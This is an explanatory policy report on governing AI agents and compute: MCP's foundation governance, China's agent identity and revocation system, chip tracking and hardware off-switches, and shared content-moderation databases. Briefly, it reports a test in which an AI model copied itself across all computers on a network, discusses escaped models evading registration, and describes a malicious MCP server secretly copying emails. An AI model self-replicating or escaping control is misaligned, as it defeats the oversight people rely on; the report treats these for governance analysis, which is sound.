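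The foundation controls the budget and decides which other projects to admit. Its charter allows at most eight platinum members, the top tier. Since the launch, these have been Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares a single board seat, and the two lowest tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and additional platinum seats. During that period, a ninth company could become a platinum member only if one of the eight left or all three agreed to add a seat.

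Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could favor their employers' models, block features that would help a competitor, or leave out a security measure that their employers dislike. They do not claim that anyone has abused this authority. Everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight platinum companies, and three people hold posts in both the project and the foundation.

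They compare this structure with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after most of the protocols that run the internet.

| | MCP and its foundation | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Anyone may contribute, but board seats depend on the membership tier | Anyone may take part, and there is no membership |
| Choosing leaders | Companies appoint board members, and maintainers join the leadership by invitation | Ten randomly drawn contributors appoint most of them |
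| Length of term | Life, for lead maintainers | Mostly two years |
| Removing a leader | The community has no procedure | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote |

A person can qualify for the IETF's nominating committee draw by attending three of the last five meetings. The committee serves for a year. Because its members are selected at random, a company can't easily know in advance who will choose the IETF's leaders. Those leaders can be recalled, so they have to care what ordinary participants think.

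People take part in the IETF as individuals, but technology companies pay some of them to do so full time, and employees of a handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. Some critics say that a confrontational working style keeps non-profit organizations out. A few thousand specialists make decisions for billions of users who never chose them. The IETF is therefore better evidence that participants can hold leaders to account than that the public can.

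Other Linux Foundation projects suggest that MCP could share control among more people, though its defenders can argue that a young project needs a few people with a consistent vision. Contributors to Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many computers, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer with powers like those at MCP, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the PyTorch rule without slowing down any technical decision. The three-year veto is the only part of MCP's current arrangement that has an end date.

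The security argument for central control is harder to answer. The encrypted version of the web's basic protocol became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Free security certificates, browser warnings about unencrypted sites and an American rule for federal websites finally changed this. A central authority that can impose fixes early might spare MCP decades of similar delay. Attackers have already exploited the MCP ecosystem. An unofficial server for the Postmark email service worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

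A protocol's leaders can also decline to impose a fix. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software would run commands from an agent's configuration without checking them. One proposed remedy was to let agents launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, and that application developers should add safeguards. Anthropic had a reasonable ground for refusing the remedy, which would have broken every existing server that starts through such a command. The remedy would also have required someone to decide which servers count as verified. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the official software warns users about unverified servers and large organizations demand verification for critical ones. That would probably make agents safer, but it would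 also create a list that tool makers would need to be on.

### Why an open standard can still have gatekeepers

Email shows how control can concentrate around a protocol that remains open. Anyone may still run a mail server, but Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo now decide in practice what reaches most inboxes. In the early 2000s, volunteers and network administrators kept shared lists of spammers and argued about them in public. As spam became an industry, good filtering came to require data on how huge numbers of senders behaved, which only the largest providers had. The main industry forum for setting good practice restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. Gamba and colleagues point out that users got much less spam, while small senders lost any effective way to challenge the filters.

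A technical change can also take away a capability without anyone banning it. In 2019 Google announced a new interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. The old interface let an ad blocker inspect each request that a web page made and cancel it. With the new one, the blocker has to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and Google limits the length of the list. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much the change weakened ad blockers. But Firefox kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there, so users who cared could switch browsers.

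These cases are suggestive, but the researchers chose them for variety, not at random, and acknowledge that the spam case does not show whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of public debate. In both cases, the companies running the dominant products made the final decisions, whatever the published standard allowed. MCP's specification is openly licensed, and anyone can run their own agent software and servers. But most people's agents run on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which servers those agents may call.

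One way a standards body can limit this is to write down whose interests come first. The Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body, directs that protocol decisions favor end users when interests conflict, and the World Wide Web Consortium ranks users above website authors and browser makers. Gamba and colleagues want the Agentic AI Foundation to give user and public-interest representatives formal standing, and to let people challenge a specification for harming users. The foundation could also publish its decisions on budget and membership, as the MCP project already does for technical discussions. None of this would oblige a provider to let its customers' agents call a competitor's server, because standards bodies control the format and it takes a regulator or a competitor to influence the companies that use it.

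### China's system for identifying agents

A shop cannot tell from a shared format who is responsible for the agent placing an order. China has built a national system to establish this. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in unusual detail. The lead author runs a company that helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the others work for government bodies involved in the system or in identity registration. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the paper is nearly the only account of how it works. It also openly discusses the design's weaknesses.

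The system ties an agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to anyone who deals with the agent. To do this, it divides the information between two government agencies. A person first proves their identity, including by a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry confirms to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, that the person is real, and gives it a reference number instead of a name. The person then registers an agent with the center, which issues a credential stating that the agent is tied to a verified person. People need only one identity check, however many agents they register.

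| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A service that the agent uses | The agent's address and a record of its calls | The reference number and the name |
| State Information Center | The agent and the reference number | The name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the name | The agent |

A service can choose whether to ask for the credential. If it does, the agent's software produces a new proof for each call, and the service records it. This software is an MCP server, so China's identity system currently relies on a protocol whose leaders all work for American technology companies.

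Suppose an agent takes a deposit for goods that never arrive. The buyer cannot find out who owns the agent and has to go to the authorities. A trace then works as follows:

1. The service where the sale took place hands over its record, which identifies the agent.
2. The legal authority orders the State Information Center to provide the reference number linked to that agent.
3. The authority orders the Ministry of Public Security to say whose number it is.
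4. The authority puts the two answers together and has a name. Neither agency has learned the other's half, and nobody tells the person.

This protects people better than a single database would, because a thief or corrupt employee at either agency would get only half of the link, and no company has a list of names to sell or leak. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues say that a government able to compel both can identify anyone. The ministry also runs China's police, so in a police investigation the State Information Center may be the only one of the two agencies outside the investigators' own ministry. As with Germany's Luca app, requiring two parties to cooperate gives little protection if both agree.

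A revocation takes fewer steps. An authorized government agency sends the State Information Center a formal request, and the center blocks the reference number without needing to know whose it is. Services that check credentials then reject that person's agents the next time they call, so one revocation can cut off all of them at once. The center could technically do this without a request, and only its procedures forbid it. He and colleagues call the revocation power a "pseudonymous kill switch". They say the rules do not yet settle which agencies may use it, whether it cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, how a person could appeal, or whether anyone will publish figures.

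The law and official policy also restrict traces, but again no technical control would reject an improper order. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check whether officials identified the right people for the right reasons. The design prevents this because anyone who could combine the logs would also hold both halves of the link. He and his colleagues suggest an independent body with the power to demand both sets of records, along with sunset clauses and published totals. They present these as needed reforms and do not say that any of them exists.

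They also expect function creep. Officials who may trace agents for serious crimes could later do so for minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. This would require a wider list of acceptable legal orders but no change to the software. Because all of a person's agents share one reference number, the State Information Center can already assemble a profile of everything that person has registered, and a single order would link that profile to a name.

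When He and colleagues wrote, binding an agent to a person was legally voluntary, and people could run unregistered agents. They acknowledge that the practical pressure to register will grow as more services demand the credential. Pressure to register for India's Aadhaar number grew in the same way.

The number of services that check credentials also determines how much harm a revocation does. If an agent needs 20 services for its work and two of them check credentials, an owner who loses the credential can still use the agent with the other 18. If 19 of them check, the credential is in effect a permit, and revoking it almost bans the owner from using agents.

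In July 2026 the system was complete, and its operators planned to open it to the public by the end of September. It is unclear whether they did so on time, or whether any service requires the credential yet. He and his colleagues have promised to publish figures on registrations and traces after the launch, if the government approves, and to report unfavorable results as prominently as favorable ones. They add that a low number of traces would not prove that the system deters crime, since it could also mean that few people use it.

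The Chinese government is also working on agent standards. On 26 June 2026 it announced seven guidance documents that introduce a domestic agent protocol, partly to improve traceability and identity management, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The documents cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The South China Morning Post called the identifiers "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). It is not clear how these documents relate to the two-agency system. A domestic protocol would give Chinese developers an alternative to MCP, but agents that supported only one protocol could not use tools built for the other.

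### Wallets and private checks

The European Union takes a different approach to identity for people. Its digital wallet lets users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal, so they could prove their age without giving a name. He and colleagues compare this with their own design and find three problems with using it for agents. Users may choose to reveal nothing, an agent making thousands of decisions cannot keep asking its owner what to disclose, and a court has no built-in way to identify an owner who won't cooperate. They are criticizing a rival approach, and someone who fears the government more than fraudsters might consider the third problem the wallet's main advantage.

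They also criticize the technical plans for the EU's wallet. EU law requires issuers of wallet credentials to get permission before tracking how people use them. But under the current plans, a credential carries the same digital signature every time its owner shows it, so an issuer that obtained a copy from a shop could recognize the signature and link the purchase to the owner. The law would then be the only protection against tracking, a weakness that the Chinese system shares.

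Cryptographers have long known of a third option, in which several independent parties each hold part of a key, and a set number of them, say four out of six, must cooperate to reveal a name. It would be mathematically impossible for fewer than four to trace someone improperly. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better than their own system does. They rejected it because it would have required rebuilding China's national identity service, and because the state would probably appoint the holders anyway.

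In most countries, however, private companies are doing more than governments to decide which agents get access to websites and other services. Identity companies such as Okta and Ping Identity sell systems that register a business's agents, tie each to a verified person or organization and record what it does. Websites use security companies to keep out unwanted software. Cloudflare, for example, offers any website a free tool called Turnstile that can block agents. Cloudflare also holds one of the eight platinum seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, so it has a say in both how agents connect to tools and whether they can access websites, though this is not evidence of misconduct.

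Websites once relied on voluntary rules for automated visitors and detected them by signs such as inhumanly fast requests. Agents can now use an ordinary browser in which their owner is already logged in, so they are hard to tell apart from the owner. Some platforms have responded with legal threats and lawsuits. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, and a preliminary ruling in that case suggests that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). If other courts agree, American platforms could exclude an agent even when its owner is entitled to use the site.

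Pattison and colleagues object that platforms and security companies can block agents almost at will, and often do so secretly. They argue that an agent acting within its owner's instructions is more like a browser than a separate visitor, so people should by default be able to send an agent wherever they could go themselves. Platforms should say which agents they block and why, and should use the mildest restriction that deals with a real risk. In return, agents should identify themselves. Where a person could visit a site anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it, without saying who.

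Platforms have reasonable replies. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Agents also don't look at advertisements, which pay for much of the web. Pattison and colleagues accept that the cost of traffic can justify restrictions but doubt that lost advertising revenue can, since the law lets people use ad blockers. They also argue that an agent gains nothing for itself by visiting a site. This argument is less convincing, because the company running the agent may keep useful data, and the website cannot easily check whether it does.

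Private blocks are harder to challenge than users might suppose. American antitrust law generally doesn't require companies to help their competitors. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a platform that misled customers about blocking, but its power to write broad new rules is weak. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for agents. In China a person would at least know which institution had revoked a credential, although the appeal procedure is undecided. Someone whose agent fails on an American website may not learn that the site blocked it.

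### The case for identifying agents

Preventing fraud is the most immediate reason to identify agents. If one person can cheaply create thousands of agents that look like separate customers, that person can easily manipulate online votes, reviews and payments based on popularity. Chan and colleagues cite the case of someone who artificially generated music and streamed it from multiple fake accounts, taking millions of dollars from Spotify. Requiring each account to lead back to a real person would have made this much harder.

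Identification also matters for liability, because the victim of an anonymous agent has nobody to sue, even with a complete record of what the agent did. Chan and colleagues add that people may be more willing to deal with agents if they know they can seek redress, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing company has checked the driver. An identifier can also connect the parts of a harmful task that one agent has divided among several others, even if each part would look innocent by itself.

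*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that registration should be a condition of taking part in the economy. Every agent that does anything of consequence would have a registered, legally responsible owner, and other parties would turn away agents that didn't. The paper argues that this would also help contain AI models that copy themselves. In a simplified test by Anthropic that made it trivially easy to break into other machines, an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four out of five attempts. A model that escaped this way would have no owner to hold responsible, and it could not buy more computing power if sellers dealt only with registered agents.

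Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that registration would not stop such a model from breaking into computers and using them without paying. The benefit also depends on nearly everyone refusing unregistered agents, because a model needs only one careless seller. Such widespread refusal is what worries people who fear that an identifier will become a permit.

One argument for registering agents is that companies, ships and cars must be registered too. The comparison with cars is reasonable for an agent that manages other people's money or controls machinery, but much weaker for one that compares train times. People don't have to register to walk down a street or sell their own furniture. If agents become the normal way to use the internet, compulsory registration would apply to activities that have never required it, such as reading a newspaper or asking a medical question.

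Registration also identifies honest people more reliably than criminals. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because every earlier system that required real names has produced one. A fraudster could pay someone to pass the face check once, then register any number of agents in that person's name, so tracing those agents would lead to the wrong person. People whom the face check wrongly rejects could not register at all, and such errors are more common for some demographic groups.

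Seals of approval can mislead as well. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

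Most of the benefits do not require people to give their names to the services they use. A music service needs to know that 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people, and a shop needs to know that it could find an agent's owner if something went wrong. Only a court or an investigator needs to know who the owner is. China's design gives businesses this kind of assurance without revealing the owner's identity to them. The power to revoke credentials is a harder problem, because it grows as more services rely on the system, however well the system protects people's names.

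### Making it practical to leave

The right to leave a protocol matters little if no tools work outside it. Developers who dislike MCP's leadership can copy the specification and develop their own version, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a competitor could succeed, because many of the companies that might back one already support MCP through the foundation. Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, joined the same foundation in August 2026. A more realistic way to leave is to change providers while keeping the protocol. This works only if hosted agents accept servers that their provider did not choose and users can take their settings and records with them. Regulators could require both of the largest providers without taking over the specification.

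The most useful rule for identity systems would be that no single issuer's credential is compulsory. A service that needs to know that someone is accountable could accept a government credential, a bank's confirmation, or a refundable deposit large enough to cover likely losses. India already has a similar rule for banks and phone companies that use Aadhaar. Having several issuers would also weaken the kill switch, since a person cut off by one could apply to another. Fraudsters could do the same, but in the worst cases a court could hold a hearing and then issue an order that binds every issuer.

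Services could also ask for identification only when an agent does something risky. An agent could read public pages without a credential, prove that a real person authorized it before posting a comment, and provide a traceable credential before borrowing money. Losing a credential would then stop only some activities. When a service rejects an agent, it should tell the agent's user why and how to appeal.

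At present, people whose agents are shut out can usually do the task themselves, so those who refuse a credential lose time but not access. Businesses could remove this considerable safeguard without meaning to. Once most customers use agents, a company may close its phone line or stop maintaining its website for human visitors to save money. A law requiring essential services such as banking, healthcare and benefits to keep an ordinary way for people to use them without an agent would protect people who refuse a credential, as well as those who don't want an agent.

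## Could chip tracking and verification be turned to wider control?

An AI agent needs chips to run, but it can do without a credential if enough services will deal with it anyway. A government that could switch off the most powerful chips would therefore have more control over AI than anyone who runs a protocol or an identity system. No government is known to have that power today. But systems for tracking chips are spreading, and some of the hardware that researchers have proposed for checking how people use chips could also disable the chips.

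### Why chips attract regulators

Compute governance means influencing AI through the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from buyers. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, and a site that uses so much electricity is hard to hide. Officials can count chips and measure how much computing the chips do. A few companies also dominate several steps of chip production, so the supply chain is a chokepoint, much as Swift is for payment messages.

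Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain depend on developers' own figures on their use of computing power and have no independent technical way to check them.

### Recording, verifying and restricting

Suppose a company owns a data center with 10,000 advanced chips. A government could ask for three things:

- **A record:** a registry lists the chips, their owner and their address. Officials learn who has the chips but not what they are doing.
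- **Verification:** the company says that it has not trained a model above some legal limit, and the chips produce evidence that an inspector can check.
- **A restriction:** the chips stop working, or work more slowly, unless the company has permission to use them.

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms in a similar way and rates how close each is to practical use. Records are the easiest, because cloud companies already log which chips their customers use and for how long, for billing. Verification is partly possible now. Software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to disguise the work.

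The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature. A chip that reliably counts its own calculations for a regulator still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years.

Restrictions built into chips may also be the hardest for governments to accept. A registry requires a country to give up some secrecy, while a built-in restriction could let foreigners interfere with its economy or armed forces. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to compute governance.

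### One counter, three uses

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its calculations, memory use and power consumption. Their designers meant them for debugging, but Ansari describes a proposal to adapt them for regulation. The change could happen in stages:

1. The owner reads the counter to see how hard the chip is working.
2. The chip sends a digitally signed total to an inspector, who can check whether the owner stayed below a limit.
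3. Engineers add a maximum to the counter. When the chip reaches it, the owner needs a new license to continue.

The same counter could serve all three functions. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter chips, because it builds on existing hardware, but also the least secure against a determined opponent.

A stronger design adds a "guarantee processor", which sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival countries could use such processors to make verifiable claims about what their chips have done and will do. Verification is enough for a claim about the past, such as that a chip took no part in a banned training run, but a claim about the future also requires restricting the chip, because its future behavior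 is guaranteed only if it is unable to do anything else.

Their proposals include rulesets that states could update without replacing the chips. This would help states respond to new dangers, but it would also make new restrictions easier to impose. States that had agreed to block one hazardous kind of training could later use the hardware already installed to block models they disliked for political reasons.

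### The limits proposed in 2024

Sastry and colleagues gave an early warning about this. They listed the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial and strategic secrets. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, but they suggested five limits:

1. Leave out small-scale computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
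2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use these controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
4. Regularly reconsider which technologies to control.
5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

Exempting small-scale computing works best if the limit is physical. If manufacturers put a mechanism only in data-center chips, officials who later want to restrict home computers will have no mechanism there to activate, whereas they could lower a numerical limit set by regulation. Regular reviews are also weak by themselves, because a control can survive a review that nobody takes seriously. A sunset clause would strengthen them, though Congress's repeated extensions of the cyber threat-sharing law show that renewal can also become a formality.

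The third limit would exclude many tempting uses. Ordinary fraud, for example, would not justify a mechanism that stops chips in advance, because a court can deal with it after it happens. The risk that a model could help someone start a pandemic might justify such a mechanism.

### Can owners refuse verification?

Verification seems much less dangerous than restriction, because the owner can refuse it. If a company doesn't provide evidence, the inspector remains unconvinced, but the company's chips keep running. A chip that can only verify also has no off switch for a hacker or a future government to use.

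However, other people's choices can make it harder to refuse. Good verification hardware would create ideal conditions for this process, known as unravelling. If nine out of ten data centers prove that they have trained nothing dangerous, inspectors will suspect the tenth, even if its owner only wants to protect trade secrets.

Sellers could also refuse to supply companies that won't accept verification. If such a company needed to replace a fifth of its original chips every year and couldn't buy more, it would have 80% of them left after one year and 40% after three, even if nobody switched any off.

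At the international level, Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter violations by retaliating against those they detect. A state could not opt out simply by using chips without guarantee processors, because the planned registry would cover those chips too, along with other relevant chips, chip factories and data centers. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations.

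The freedom to refuse verification is therefore limited, but it still matters. A boycott or a sanction usually takes months to do serious damage, which gives the owner time to negotiate, go to court or find another supplier, but a license that the chip enforces can expire overnight. To preserve that difference, engineers would have to build chips that can produce evidence but have no means of acting on it. Like data minimization, this would protect people against a later change in the law, at least until the owners replaced their chips.

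### Location checks in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the closest thing to a working example. The free software tracks chips and checks daily that nobody has altered the configuration of the two newest generations. Nvidia denied at the launch that its chips contained any "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

The freedom to refuse the software shrank within a year.

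| Date | Who had to use Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody |
| Early November 2026 | Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to be official Nvidia partners, according to press reports |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia announced a requirement for all "neoclouds" outside the United States |

Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites Bloomberg for the report about Southeast Asia. If the report is right, Nvidia first offered a benefit only to companies that joined and then extended the requirement to others, as American customs officials had done with airlines.

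Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement omits the start date, the list of covered chips, what happens to a company that refuses, and whether the bureau will receive data outside audits. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

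Nvidia can put pressure on neoclouds without a kill switch, because it decides who gets new chips while demand exceeds supply. It reportedly now requires them to give it lists of their customers and each customer's computing needs before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the original report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment.

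The demand for customer lists reflects a gap in location tracking. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip, according to an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Voltgrid News. But since 19 November, the US government has also required a license for overseas data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and enforcing that rule takes information about customers as well as chips. The authorities therefore now want to know who rents the chips as well as where the chips are. This change came through a published rule and does not by itself show that Fleet Intelligence collects more than before.

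The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would add a legal requirement. By July 2026 there was a move to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing.

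*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would require the Commerce Department to mandate a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of enactment. The department could choose on-site inspections instead of electronic signals, so chips would not necessarily have to report their own location. The final version may differ.

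Two other provisions would let officials expand the system. The department would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and could then require any it considered appropriate within another two years. Congress would therefore authorize stronger measures before anyone had chosen them. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who supports the bill and has no legal training, wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty. Rehman is thus openly proposing a second purpose for the record before it exists.

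Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text had not been published by the next day.

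By early December 2026, an optional feature had become a commercial condition for one group of customers, though no law required it. On the scale used for the earlier government schemes, Fleet Intelligence scores 1 for purpose, 1 for compulsion and 0 for control. The control score is 0 because Nvidia has set the terms from the start. The Chip Security Act could raise the compulsion score to 2 if the Commerce Department made this kind of tracking the only practical way to comply.

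### Five states and an off switch

If states ever build restrictions into chips, they will have to decide who controls those restrictions. Sharing control among several parties is an obvious way to stop one government from abusing it, and Sastry and colleagues include this among their ideas for preventing risky training runs.

Trust is difficult even between two parties. Aarne and Petrie consider having two rival blocs each build the protective enclosure for the other's chips. They advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Another option is to send everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either might be able to stop the chips.

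Suppose five states jointly license the most powerful chips. Each license lasts a month, and the chips stop working unless enough states sign the next one. In normal times, each state independently refuses to sign with probability 0.1.

If any one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all five states refuse, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If all five must sign, a single refusal stops the chips, and the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If three must sign, the chips stop when three, four or five states refuse. Those probabilities are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.009.

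These are the risks for one month. Over a year, the chance of at least one shutdown is about 10% if three of the five signatures are needed, and over 99% if all five are.

Real states would not decide independently. Allies consult one another, and a powerful state can pressure the rest. Several governments may also rely on the same mistaken intelligence report. The United States and the EU acted together when they cut Russian banks off from Swift, so counting them as two separate safeguards would have been misleading. The third column of the table assumes that three of the five states are allies that always make the same choice, with a 0.1 probability that all three refuse.

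| Signatures needed | Shutdown if all decide independently | Shutdown if three allies act together | Shutdown in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.998 |

If three signatures are needed, the alliance makes a shutdown almost 12 times as likely, because the allies can stop the chips by themselves. If all five are needed, the alliance makes a shutdown less likely, because there are fewer separate decisions that could cause one. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how widely power is shared unless one also knows who the signatories are.

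The last column shows the drawback of making shutdown difficult. Suppose a model running on the chips is attacking power grids, and the chips should stop. Some governments doubt the evidence or depend on the chips for their own work, so each refuses to sign with a probability of only 0.7, again independently. The rule that protected best against a wrongful shutdown, under which one signature is enough to keep the chips running, is now the worst, with an 83% chance that they will continue.

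States could reduce this conflict by limiting the first response. Aarne and Petrie's scheme includes a baseline ruleset as a fallback. If such a ruleset blocked large training runs but allowed ordinary services, a hospital in a sixth country with no vote could keep using its software while the five states argued.

They could also allow any two states to impose a one-week pause, and require three refusals for anything longer. In the emergency, the chance of a pause would be about 97%. But in normal times the states would cause about one unnecessary pause a year, stopping every licensed chip in the world for a week.

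## Could safety cooperation among AI companies shut out or bind everyone else?

States would need a treaty to license chips jointly, but a few AI companies could limit what they build by agreeing among themselves. In November 2026 two of OpenAI's leaders proposed such limits. An agreement like this would not legally bind other developers, but they might depend on its signatories for computing power. The closest precedent is social media companies' joint effort since 2016 to keep terrorist propaganda off their sites.

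### A shared database of extremist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a database of hashes. A hash is a number that a program calculates from an image, video or document. GIFCT uses cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies because changing one pixel produces a completely different number. It also uses perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so they can match cropped or compressed copies too.

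Suppose a perceptual hash has 256 ones and zeros, and a company treats two images as the same if their hashes differ in at most 30 places. A blurred copy might differ in 12 places and an unrelated photo in about 128. Raising the limit to 60 would catch copies that were edited more heavily, but it would also match more unrelated images. Even a perfect match can flag legitimate material, since a news report may show the same footage as a propaganda video.

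A match happens in four steps:

1. A member company finds a video that meets the forum's published criteria.
2. It adds the video's hash to the database, with labels for the type of content and the group behind it, but no user data.
3. Other members compare the hashes in the database with content on their own sites.
4. A member that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the post.

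The companies modeled their database of terrorist content on databases of child abuse images. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that they hesitated at first, because people disagree much more about what counts as terrorist content than about what counts as a child abuse image. One executive predicted that governments "would all come knocking". European legislators then threatened to pass a law unless the companies acted voluntarily, and the companies announced the database by the end of 2016.

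The forum's hash database originally covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, the forum added footage that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to such material. By the end of 2024, about 91% of the hashes had a label for the kind of behavior, according to GIFCT (2025), and about three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorism, which is much harder to define than membership of a list.

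The database then held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, and the forum had 33 members. Seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok and Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

### Who runs it and who can check it

Applicants to GIFCT must publicly ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. These conditions led four applicants to publish their first transparency report in 2024. But the forum's advisory committee wanted criteria that companies with fewer resources could meet. Its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) also notes that many new members were subsidiaries of other companies, and that many higher-risk platforms might not want to join.

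Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on GIFCT's board, according to its *Governance*. The other members elect up to two more companies each year, so these three founders can always outvote them. Most of the advisory committee comes from civil society, with a minority from governments and international bodies. The board may ignore the committee's advice if it explains why.

Only members can use the database. They can record whether they agree with a hash, but at the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had feedback. Nearly all of it was favorable, which is weak evidence that the other 98% are correct. GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022) says they do not, and refers questions about specific content to the member companies. A user whose post is removed can therefore appeal to the company that removed it, but a different company may have supplied the hash.

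Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. One company's mistake can spread to many sites, and it becomes harder to tell who made it. A joint announcement also makes the companies appear to be acting responsibly, even if nobody can check what they did. After the Christchurch attack, members said they had added more than 800 hashes to their shared database, but outsiders could not tell whether these included legitimate news reports.

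Douek also sees good reasons to cooperate. When the messaging service Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, the users moved to a smaller service and then to a third. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site popular with the group's supporters, and he had trouble moderating Arabic. Joining the forum gave him a way to find propaganda without banning all Arabic content, which he might otherwise have had to do. Sharing tools can help a small company survive and protect its users' speech.

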